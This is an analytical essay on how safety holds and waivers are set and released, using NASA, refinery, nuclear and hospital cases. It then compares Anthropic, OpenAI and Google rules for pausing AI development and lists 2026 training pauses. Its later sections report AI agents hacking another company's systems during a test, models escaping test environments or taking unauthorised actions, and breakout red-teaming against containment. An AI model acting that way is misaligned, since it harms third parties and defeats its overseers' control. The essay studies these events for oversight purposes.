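BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of NASA's in-flight anomalies. Unlike the experiments, this study follows an organisation over years, but it lacks their random assignment because the researchers could not control which leaders emphasised safety. Good evidence for the whole theory would need both random assignment and a long period of observation in the same study.

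### The missing experiment on records

None of these experiments varied whether people had to document an override. The closest are the near-miss studies, which changed what participants read or understood about an earlier event. They suggest that the next reader would be more careful if the record included how close a part came to failing, not just that it held. But in a workplace someone has to write that record, often in a hurry and about their own decision. They may fill in the box without explaining anything, as the Riyadh doctors did when they typed "Gjgfh".

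In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign crews to one of three rules for overriding a hold. One group could proceed without writing anything, another would need a signature, and a third would have to state what was wrong and why it was safe to continue. Over the following year, the researchers would occasionally plant a tagged part with a real fault and remove it before it could hurt anyone. They would compare how many of these faults each group caught at the beginning and end of the year.

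The test would need many crews. Suppose that by the end of the year, crews with no records catch 60 per cent of the planted faults and crews with full records catch 80 per cent. If each crew gets one planted fault at that stage, the researchers would need about 80 crews per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the catch rates were 70 and 80 per cent, the researchers would need about 290 crews per group.

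The researchers would also have to count how often crews hang tags. If the written explanation is tiresome enough, an inspector may leave a doubtful part untagged to avoid an argument with colleagues. The group with full records might then override fewer holds only because it placed fewer.

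## Rules for releasing a hold, and the evidence on whether they work

Industries that depend on holds have not waited for an experiment on records before writing rules for ending them. Of the six rules described below, only the hard stop has been tested in a randomised trial, at two American hospitals. The other five are based mainly on the judgement of engineers and accident investigators.

| Rule | Failure it should prevent | Best evidence |
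|---|---|---|
| Write the release condition when the hold begins | People settle later for whatever condition the work already meets | Expert judgement only |
| Give the release decision to someone independent of the schedule | The person who is running late decides that the work is safe | Before-and-after comparison, but a weak one |
| Put an expiry date on every waiver | A temporary override becomes permanent because nobody looks at it again | Expert judgement only |
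| Cap repeat waivers | Each renewal becomes grounds for the next | Expert judgement only |
| Keep a register of open overrides that senior managers read | Overrides pile up and nobody sees the total | Expert judgement only |
| Use a hard stop | People dismiss a warning out of habit | Randomised trial, which measured prescribing and not patients' health |

"Expert judgement" here includes lessons from individual accidents.

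### Setting the release condition in advance

Someone who writes the release condition on the first day of a hold does not yet know which answer will be convenient. In 1985, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center came to accept a presentation as enough to satisfy a launch constraint that should have required a fix.

IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, contains a detailed scheme for this. These systems detect a dangerous condition, such as an overfull tank, and close a valve or stop a pump. Technicians sometimes have to bypass them for testing or repair, and the plant then runs without that protection.

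The standard requires plants to plan how a bypass will end before anyone needs to use one. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes a clause saying that the safety system's written requirements must describe how staff will control and then clear bypasses. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes other clauses. Operators must know the maximum time allowed and what to do before they remove the bypass. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that "compensating measures" are in place and reduce the risk enough. These measures are temporary, planned and documented substitutes for the missing protection, such as a worker who watches the tank level. Bypasses should also leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working.

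The American nuclear criteria, in *Appendix B to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply the same idea to parts and construction work. Instructions must include acceptance criteria, and someone other than the person who did the work must inspect it. Inspection records must identify the inspector, the result and the action taken on any deficiency, so a record that says only "OK to proceed" would not comply.

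These criteria were in force throughout the trouble at Zimmer, so having them on paper is not enough. The NRC still finds breaches, and its *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* lists suppliers cited over their handling of nonconforming parts. The latest entry is from August 2024 and the one before it from August 2016. The gap may reflect better compliance or fewer inspections.

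In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed an optional quality-assurance framework that reactor companies could use instead of these criteria. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the new criteria would vary with how much each part matters to safety, and that the NRC could stop overseeing some suppliers. The NRC's chairman said the commission hoped to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If this led to fewer holds on trivial faults, workers might take the remaining ones more seriously. But less oversight would remove one of the few sources of information on whether suppliers respect their holds.

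### An independent releaser: NASA after Columbia

Warwick reports that the Columbia investigators had no confidence in renewed vigilance alone to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. They therefore proposed an independent engineering authority over requirements and waivers. An engineer whose job does not depend on the launch date should find it easier to keep refusing bad waivers after the shock of an accident has faded.

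This reform was slow to build. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required only a detailed plan for the authority before the next flight, with annual progress reports to Congress afterwards. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), an official panel, checked NASA's work on the 15 recommendations due before the shuttle flew again. In an interim report, the panel had found the plan for the authority still unfinished and the authority itself "a long time away from evaluation".

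The panel's final report, released in August 2005, credited NASA with significant strides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Seen as Improving but With a Ways to Go*, but seven of the 26 members added a critique of about 20 pages. They wrote that the agency still put schedule ahead of safety, followed lax engineering practices and was unwilling to learn from its mistakes. Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, reports that they blamed poor leadership. In the critique, O'Leary, Wegner and the other dissenters warned that checking the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment.

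The panel judged NASA against the faults found in 2003, so this is a rough before-and-after comparison. It is weak because nobody counted anything comparable in both periods, such as how many waivers engineers requested and how many NASA refused. The critics were also a minority, and the authority had barely started work. Their critique is better evidence that such a reform takes years to change an organisation than that it fails.

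A later mission suggests that success also depends on leaders' attitude to risk. In 2024 two NASA astronauts flew to the space station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner. The flight was planned to last 8 to 14 days, but the propulsion system developed faults in orbit, and NASA brought the spacecraft home without them after 93 days. Investigators finished their report in November 2025. NASA's statement, reproduced by NASA Watch (2026), lists leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns among the causes of risks that did not meet the agency's own standards for human spaceflight. The investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant", according to Michigan Public (2026).

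According to Aerospace America, they also found that NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that it lacked the knowledge to certify the spacecraft with confidence. An independent releaser who is free of the schedule but must rely on the project's own account of the hardware cannot judge a waiver properly. But NASA did refuse to put its astronauts back on a spacecraft it did not trust, which is what a working hold should achieve. One mission cannot show whether the authority has reduced the number of bad waivers overall.

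### Expiry dates and caps on renewal

An expiry date means that whoever wants to keep a waiver has to ask for it again, whereas otherwise it continues until somebody notices it and argues for ending it.

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes the strict revised procedure for bypassing safety systems that his employer, TOTAL, used at an oil refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Operators must first confirm from other signs that the instrument is faulty, and they may never bypass a safety system during an upset whose cause they don't know. The bypass can last up to 60 hours, or five shifts. The form has space for five renewals in that time, and each needs approval from the equipment's owner, a control-room operator and a supervisor.

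After 60 hours the bypass needs an "extended use" authorisation with a written justification. The refinery in effect allows one extension, because when it runs out the refinery must adopt a "long-term strategy", meaning temporary measures or changes to the plant that protect it as well as the original system did. Staff can then remove the bypass.

The form has two weaknesses. It sets no maximum length for an extension, so a supervisor could write in 2,000 hours and never need a second extension. It also lets a shift supervisor approve both the original bypass and the extension, although he is probably responsible for keeping the unit running. Deshpande writes that bypass management improved across shifts, but he gives no figures. Comparing how many bypasses overran before and after the change would have helped show whether it worked.

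Nobody seems to know what the best time limit is. An example site rule from Instrumentation Tools allows 14 days, more than five times as long as Port Arthur does, but it covers protective functions in the ordinary control system. IEC 61511 requires a maximum time but leaves the number to each plant. One of its notes suggests that designers consider enforcing time limits automatically and limiting how many bypasses can be active at once. Limiting simultaneous bypasses reduces the chance that two of them combine into an accident, but it doesn't stop people from renewing a single bypass for a year.

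A cap on renewals is also easy to evade if renewals are counted per waiver form. A crew could close a waiver on a detector and open another for the same fault the next day, resetting the count to zero. Renewals should therefore be counted per fault on each piece of equipment.

### A register that managers read

IEC 61511 requires every bypass to be authorised, logged and visibly indicated. Paper forms had made this difficult at Port Arthur, because the control-room operator, the shift supervisor and the outside operator could hold copies that showed different statuses for the same bypass. The refinery replaced the paper forms with an electronic one. Elliott, who works for the equipment supplier Schneider Electric, says software can also show an incoming shift which systems are in bypass and why. His company sells such software, but the problem is real, because an operator who does not know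 about a bypass will assume the protection is there.

Senior managers also have to read the log. NASA's tracking system contained the 1985 launch constraint, but the officials in charge of the final reviews did not know about it. Staff can reduce the number of open overrides by closing unresolved cases, but the age of each override and the number of renewals are harder to improve without resolving the underlying problems.

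A director can also check the register with simple arithmetic. In a steady state,

number open = number started per day × average duration in days

If a plant starts 20 bypasses a week and each lasts three days, about nine should be open at any time. If the register lists 30 open bypasses, the average bypass lasts ten or eleven days, even if every form has a three-day limit.

The nuclear criteria also require audits by trained people with no direct responsibility for the area they examine. That area's managers must review the results, and auditors must return to deficient areas where necessary. An auditor who walks round the plant can find unlogged bypasses that a director reading the register would miss.

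### The trial of a nearly hard stop

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is much more likely to cause bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some kept prescribing the combination. Brian Strom and his colleagues tested whether a block in the ordering software would work better. Their trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals to the block or to the usual phone calls (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*).

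The block stopped the order, and the clinician saw a message saying to cancel the other drug or, if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic, to call the pharmacy. The stop was only "nearly" hard because clinicians could also override it without calling, by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used this exception for just seven alerts, so it did not become a routine way round the block.

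The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57 per cent of 194 alerts with the block, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 occasions when the control group would have seen it. Reordering therefore fell by about half, from 86.5 to 43 per cent. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the block as 88 per cent less likely to reorder, but this figure is an adjusted reduction in the odds.

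The block also delayed needed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive drug. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine states that none of the four was harmed. The university's ethics board still ended the trial after six months of a planned seven, although it had originally questioned whether denying the block to the control group was ethical.

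The ten-minute measure makes the benefit look clearer than it was, because a case could count as a success even if the patient needed the antibiotic and the clinician gave up on ordering it. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody knows whether the benefits outweighed the harms, because the researchers had not reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs.

Whether the block does more good than harm depends on how often the drug combination causes serious bleeding and how often a delay in treatment causes something equally bad. In a rough calculation using the control group's rate, clinicians would have reordered after about 85 more of the 194 alerts, so the block prevented about 21 orders for each delayed treatment. However, the 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so the 85 orders may represent about 23 patients, or roughly six for each delay. If the combination caused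 serious bleeding in 1 patient in 50, the block would prevent about 0.11 serious bleeds per delay. It would then do more good than harm only if fewer than 11 per cent of such delays caused something equally bad. With only four delays and no recorded harm, the true proportion could easily be above or below 11 per cent.

The trial is also evidence that a strong stop can weaken over time. Successful responses were most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the two groups still differed at the end. Strom and Schinnar thought the effect might have started to wear off. The trial lasted six months, which is too short to tell where the decline would have stopped.

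A hard stop is easiest to justify when the blocked action is almost never right and waiting does little harm. Drug combinations often don't meet these conditions, because some patients need both drugs right away. For them, a soft stop with a prompt call from a pharmacist may be safer, even though clinicians in the trial's control group usually went ahead. A hard stop that blocks necessary work also tempts people to defeat it, as German factory workers did with their machine guards.

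Engineers can sometimes avoid the choice. CCPS's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, guidance from an American chemical engineers' body, recommends installing redundant devices so that staff can repair one without disabling the whole safeguard. It also recommends locks and passwords on bypasses, which make a hard stop harder to override casually but still allow a recorded override.

### A gas detector out of service

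Suppose a detector in a compressor building closes the gas supply valve when it senses a leak. It starts reporting gas, but technicians find none when they check the air with two portable detectors. They ask to bypass the faulty detector so that the compressor can keep running.

The shift manager has deliveries to meet, so a safety engineer who does not report to him makes the decision. She grants a 72-hour waiver that describes the fault and requires a worker to check the building with a portable detector every hour. Nobody may weld nearby, and the manual shutdown button stays active. Before the hold is released, a replacement detector must respond to test gas and the supply valve must close.

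We assume the building has one leak every ten years on average, a working detector misses 1 leak in 100, and the hourly patrols miss 1 in 10.

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed leak in 72 hours | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Detector working | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Detector bypassed, with patrols | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Detector bypassed, no patrols | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 10 |

The waiver adds very little risk, which is a good reason to grant it, and each renewal adds just as little. An engineer who considered the requests one at a time could therefore approve 120 in a row, and the plant would run all year with ten times the risk its designers intended.

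By Thursday morning the new detector has not arrived. Unless someone applies for a renewal, the operators have to shut the compressor down in an orderly way. They should not just end the bypass at 8 a.m., because the faulty detector is still reporting gas and would trip the compressor at once. The maintenance manager applies for a renewal. The patrol log shows 70 of 72 checks, and the supplier has promised delivery on Saturday. The engineer renews the waiver until Sunday at 8 a.m., which is the only renewal the plant's rules allow, and the register now flags the bypass to the site director.

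On Saturday the supplier delivers the wrong model and promises the right one for Wednesday. The manager asks for another three days and points out that nothing has leaked since Monday. That gives the engineer almost no information, since six days without a leak would be 99.8 per cent likely even with no detector. The log is more informative because it shows that workers have made only 49 of the 72 checks since Thursday. If leaks during the missed hours go unnoticed, the risk of a missed leak is nearly four times what the engineer assumed.

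The manager still has a fair argument. With these patrols, the chance of a missed leak in the next three days is only about 1 in 3,100. If such a leak would cost $100 million, the expected loss is about $32,000, which may be less than the cost of stopping the compressor. The main reason to refuse is the effect on later waivers. If managers learn that renewals are automatic, they have less reason to keep spare detectors or make sure the patrols happen. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is expert judgement.

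The engineer refuses, and the operators stop the compressor on Sunday morning. The manager hires a temporary detector and has it connected to the supply valve, which would give the plant the same protection as before. On Monday the technicians test the detector with gas. It responds correctly, but the valve sticks half open. They repair the valve, repeat the test and restart the compressor on Tuesday. If the waiver had required only a working detector, they would have restarted the compressor a day earlier with a valve that could not stop a leak.

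## What AI companies' written rules say about stopping

The engineer in the gas-detector example could refuse a second renewal because the plant had decided in advance how long a bypass could last and what would end it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published rules about when to pause work on an AI model. The rules are much less specific than a refinery's, and in all three a competitor's actions can affect whether the company has to stop.

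Companies began writing such rules voluntarily. The rules have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

The rules start from capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. One example is the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company has to decide which protections would make it acceptable to continue, because reaching a threshold is not a defect that engineers can repair.

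### What makes each company stop

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, commits the company to delaying development and deployment in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

There are two ways to meet this threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or the company could observe or expect AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling is a demanding standard. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, which is two normal years of growth in one.

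In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and delay its work until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match their protections and delay its work until it does.

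Neither commitment applies if one close competitor has weak safeguards, or if Anthropic cannot tell how good a competitor's safeguards are. The pressure to keep going is probably greatest in these cases. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but it does not commit to doing so.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated a day earlier and published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Whether the company now has to delay anything depends on how soon it expects a model that meets the threshold and on what it knows about its competitors.

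OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability, including biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so a Critical rating can halt training. These requirements do not depend on OpenAI being ahead of its competitors.

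OpenAI has also treated doubt as enough to justify a Critical response. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, whereas NASA's managers had expected engineers to show that a launch was unsafe.

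Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, mainly restricts the use of finished models. When a model reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company, but can continue developing it in the meantime. If the model could greatly accelerate AI research, this requirement also applies to high-risk uses inside the company. Further development is also subject to security conditions, but Google can meet them by judging its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches other companies' security for similar models.

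Google also sets "alert thresholds", meant to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. If a model triggers an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, Google may respond by changing the threshold. This could sensibly correct an oversensitive alarm, or it could repeat the pattern of the bracket limit that slipped from 10 millimetres to 7, with each alert becoming the reason to raise the next threshold. The framework also allows Google to make the thresholds more cautious when progress is so fast that the safety margin looks too small. A reader could tell these cases apart only if Google recorded each change and the evidence for it.

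### Who decides, and who finds out

At Anthropic, final decisions on risk assessments are made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The chief executive must also consider revenue and competitors, so this is not the independent release authority that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA.

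As an exception, Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable because other companies' models already pose much of the same danger, an argument it calls marginal risk analysis. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve.

Anthropic's employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer who administers it or to others. But the policy does not give them stop-work authority, which lets an offshore deckhand halt a drilling operation. An Anthropic researcher who thinks a training run is dangerous has to persuade someone else to halt it.

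According to OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review its safety determinations, and a safety committee on the board of its parent foundation may oversee them. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions reach either body.

Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee. The governance section of its framework is a single paragraph. The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework as an improvement on earlier versions but calls this section thin and notes how much depends on internal judgement.

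| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model that automates AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safeguards | High capability before release, Critical capability also during development | A critical capability level, before release and some internal uses |
| Who can order a pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with possible board oversight | An unnamed governance function, by withholding approval |
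| What ends it | A strong argument for safety, matching competitors' protections, or the loss of a significant lead | Adequate safeguards | An acceptable level of remaining risk |
| Who can release | The same two people, plus the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Company leaders, after a safety review | The same governance function |
| What outsiders learn | Risk reports every three to six months, with deletions marked | Selected findings and explanations of its rules | The framework, with possible disclosure of serious risks to governments |

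The release conditions are all less precise than "the detector must respond to test gas and the valve must close". Anthropic used to list specific controls for each level of danger, but found the lists too rigid for future models. The change is reasonable, since nobody knows exactly what a model two years from now will be able to do. But someone has to judge whether an argument is "strong" or a risk is "acceptable", and that person may also want to proceed.

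Outside readers can correct for some of this if the company publishes enough. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports why the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and describe notable departures from protections it promised earlier. It must also get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a review can add. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any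 removals and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

This review appeared in November, almost four months after the date it assessed. Anthropic's policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment and does not require the company to wait for their comments before proceeding. An outside review can therefore expose a bad decision, but the company can lift a hold without one.

### OpenAI's checks between stages

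In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023 and that models were reaching the thresholds it described. Some of OpenAI's agents had also broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. OpenAI said the stricter rules were not solely a response to this incident.

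The November post explains the newer approach, in which OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by employees and external release. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. These reviews resemble the hold points in American nuclear rules.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case could serve as a documented resolution. But it can contain a false statement as easily as any other record, as the X-ray form for the buried weld at Zimmer did, so someone has to check the evidence independently.

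During research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it cannot yet be confident that a model will behave well. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a better check than counting days without an escape because it looks for weaknesses directly, but it finds only the weaknesses those models can discover, and the next model might be better at breaking out.

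The company has also made it easier to carry out a stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, describes a "Control Room" that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, though its value depends on how quickly someone gives that order. The Control Room is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

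Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in August that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). This is a much better condition for restarting than a date, provided that the requirements do not change while people are waiting.

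### How Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made a stronger promise. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still allowed the company to deploy or store a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards in place. But under a footnote first included in version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because the risk Anthropic added would be small.

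Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, went further and dropped the general pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The company had hoped its policy would lead other developers to adopt similar ones, which would then become industry standards or inform laws. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company's conclusion that parts of this plan had worked and others had not.

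The policy describes a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9 per cent. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to 3.9 per cent. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other four above about 1.25 per cent, an increase of a quarter.

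This could happen if the careful company's research had been making everyone's models safer, or if its customers moved to a more reckless competitor. It also might not happen, and a pause might even persuade others to slow down. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but the policy gives no estimate of these effects. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it was preparing for had "not yet arisen".

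In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing openly that it would not keep its earlier promises. He argues that people had relied on those promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and aspirational goals would work better. Anthropic's policy now includes a public roadmap of such goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments".

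The goals may still have some force, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Readers can therefore check whether it made a goal easier before declaring success. In October 2026, Anthropic reported meeting a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards almost three months ahead of the target date. It also plans a new policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

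### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI made its own allowance for competitors in April 2025, six months after Anthropic's footnote and ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's framework lets the company change its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The reporter attributed the provision to growing pressure to release models quickly.

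OpenAI attached conditions to such a change. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the provision more like a waiver than a silent override. But if several companies each promised only to stay a little safer than the least careful one, they could all become less careful over time.

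Critics also argue that the 2025 framework as a whole commits OpenAI to little. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its clearer structure, but points out that it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn’t much of a commitment". The title of a 2025 paper by Coggins and colleagues similarly states that the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". On this view, the provision about competitors matters less than it seems, because the ordinary requirements already leave OpenAI much discretion.

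As part of its normal assessment of misuse, Google may conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Its framework also states that some protections have limited social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

### The case that AI companies are drifting

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI companies show the same conditions that preceded the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They identify four:

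- Production pressure comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China, and makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- False assurance comes from models that pass their tests and cause no disaster after release, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model.
- Structural secrecy separates safety researchers from the people who decide on releases.
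- Weak independent oversight leaves companies to write, apply and enforce their own rules.

The fourth condition has the most direct evidence, because the published policies state who makes the decisions. Boeing is a useful comparison because its own employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. METR's review is only a partial counterexample, because METR could disagree with Anthropic's assessment but could not block a model.

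The evidence for false assurance is weaker. Demonstrating it would require internal records in which staff justified a release by pointing to earlier ones that had gone well. Barkett and colleagues have no such records and rely mainly on other publications and on public statements by researchers who left AI companies because they thought the companies were prioritising products over safety. These researchers are well informed, but they are not a representative sample of employees.

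Barkett and colleagues also cite Sedlar and colleagues' review as consistent evidence of these conditions in every industry it examined, though it covered mostly conceptual papers. The three accidents are limited evidence too. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them so well, and accept that the cases show how drift happens, not how often it ends in disaster.

They acknowledge the main weakness of their argument, which is that resignations, revised policies and the gap between test results and real-world safety are all consistent with normalised deviance, but "they are also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They add that AI companies know much more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but doubt that awareness is enough while the pressures remain.

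Their remedies include requiring positive evidence of safety at each stage of a release and making the people who can halt it independent of those who want to ship it. OpenAI's reviews between stages appear to follow the first recommendation, but the second is harder to find in any of the three companies' rules.

### Do revisions follow safety findings or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial test to distinguish learning from normalised deviance. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitors' moves, make the language more permissive, and further entrench exceptions for competition.

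Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge, as did OpenAI for its 2025 provision. Neither company claimed to have found that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. Both were preparing for something a competitor might do, and neither named a particular release it was responding to, so the changes match the test's prediction only loosely. Anthropic's policy fits the prediction better in another respect, because its exception for competitors grew from a footnote in 2024 into a central part of the policy in 2026.

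OpenAI's 2026 rewrite looks more like learning than its response to competition the year before. The company tightened its requirements because of a serious incident and a finding about Astra's abilities.

Anthropic's change log allows a slightly wider comparison. The table shows some of its clearer revisions.

| Revision | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: full assessments every six months instead of three | Looser | Frequent tests had crowded out thorough ones |
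| October 2024: new threshold for AI research ability | Stricter | AI progress could outpace efforts to assess its dangers |
| May 2025: security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | The dangers at that level did not warrant it |
| February 2026: general pledge to pause dropped | Looser | Competitors might continue without strong protections |
| April 2026: the Trust can demand an outside review | Stricter | None in the log |
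| July 2026: fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some information was too sensitive to share widely |
| July 2026: the company must disclose that it has removed material from a report | Stricter | None in the log |

Four of these seven revisions loosened the rules, but Anthropic justified only one of those four by citing what competitors might do. This is weak evidence against the idea that competition drives every revision, because the list is selective, the October 2024 footnote on competitors is missing from the log, and a company can give a technical reason for a change it made under commercial pressure. Dropping the pledge also probably matters more than the other six revisions combined.

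Checking dates would not reveal a company's hidden motives for revising its rules. If important competitor releases happened at random, about once a month on average, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one in the 30 days before any given revision, even if the two were unrelated. With two releases a month, the chance would be 86 per cent. Safety findings also appear frequently, so a researcher could match many revisions to either cause. She would need to compare the weeks before revisions with other weeks, and have people who did not know the dates judge whether each change made the rules stricter or looser.

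Under the test, any response to competitors also counts as a sign of normalised deviance, which is too broad. Vaughan's engineers gradually came to see damage as acceptable because the shuttle kept returning safely. Anthropic announced openly that it was dropping its pledge, and gave a reason other than past luck. Its decision is better evidence of production pressure changing the rule itself. A later series of risk reports, each accepting a little more danger because the last model had caused no disaster, would be much closer to what Vaughan described.

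Such drift could have appeared in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reported in November that it had met the threshold, although a sceptic could have seen the July change as a way to avoid ever doing so. However, a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose such a risk.

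## The AI training and release pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work on AI models in 2026, mostly after a model had escaped a closed test environment or taken actions nobody had authorised. The table lists the main pauses. None of the public accounts names the person who approved a restart.

| Pause | In force | First public account | Stated condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
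| OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | No dates; over some weeks before 20 July | 20 July | None in advance |
| OpenAI: some training of models meant for customers | Two weeks, no dates | 18 August | Hardened environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | 18 August | More evidence of alignment |
| OpenAI: tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Late September | Confidence in additional safeguards |
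| OpenAI: public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | 28 September | Meeting its safety standards |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and risky training environments | Several weeks, some still paused on 31 August | 31 August | Manual review or better monitoring |
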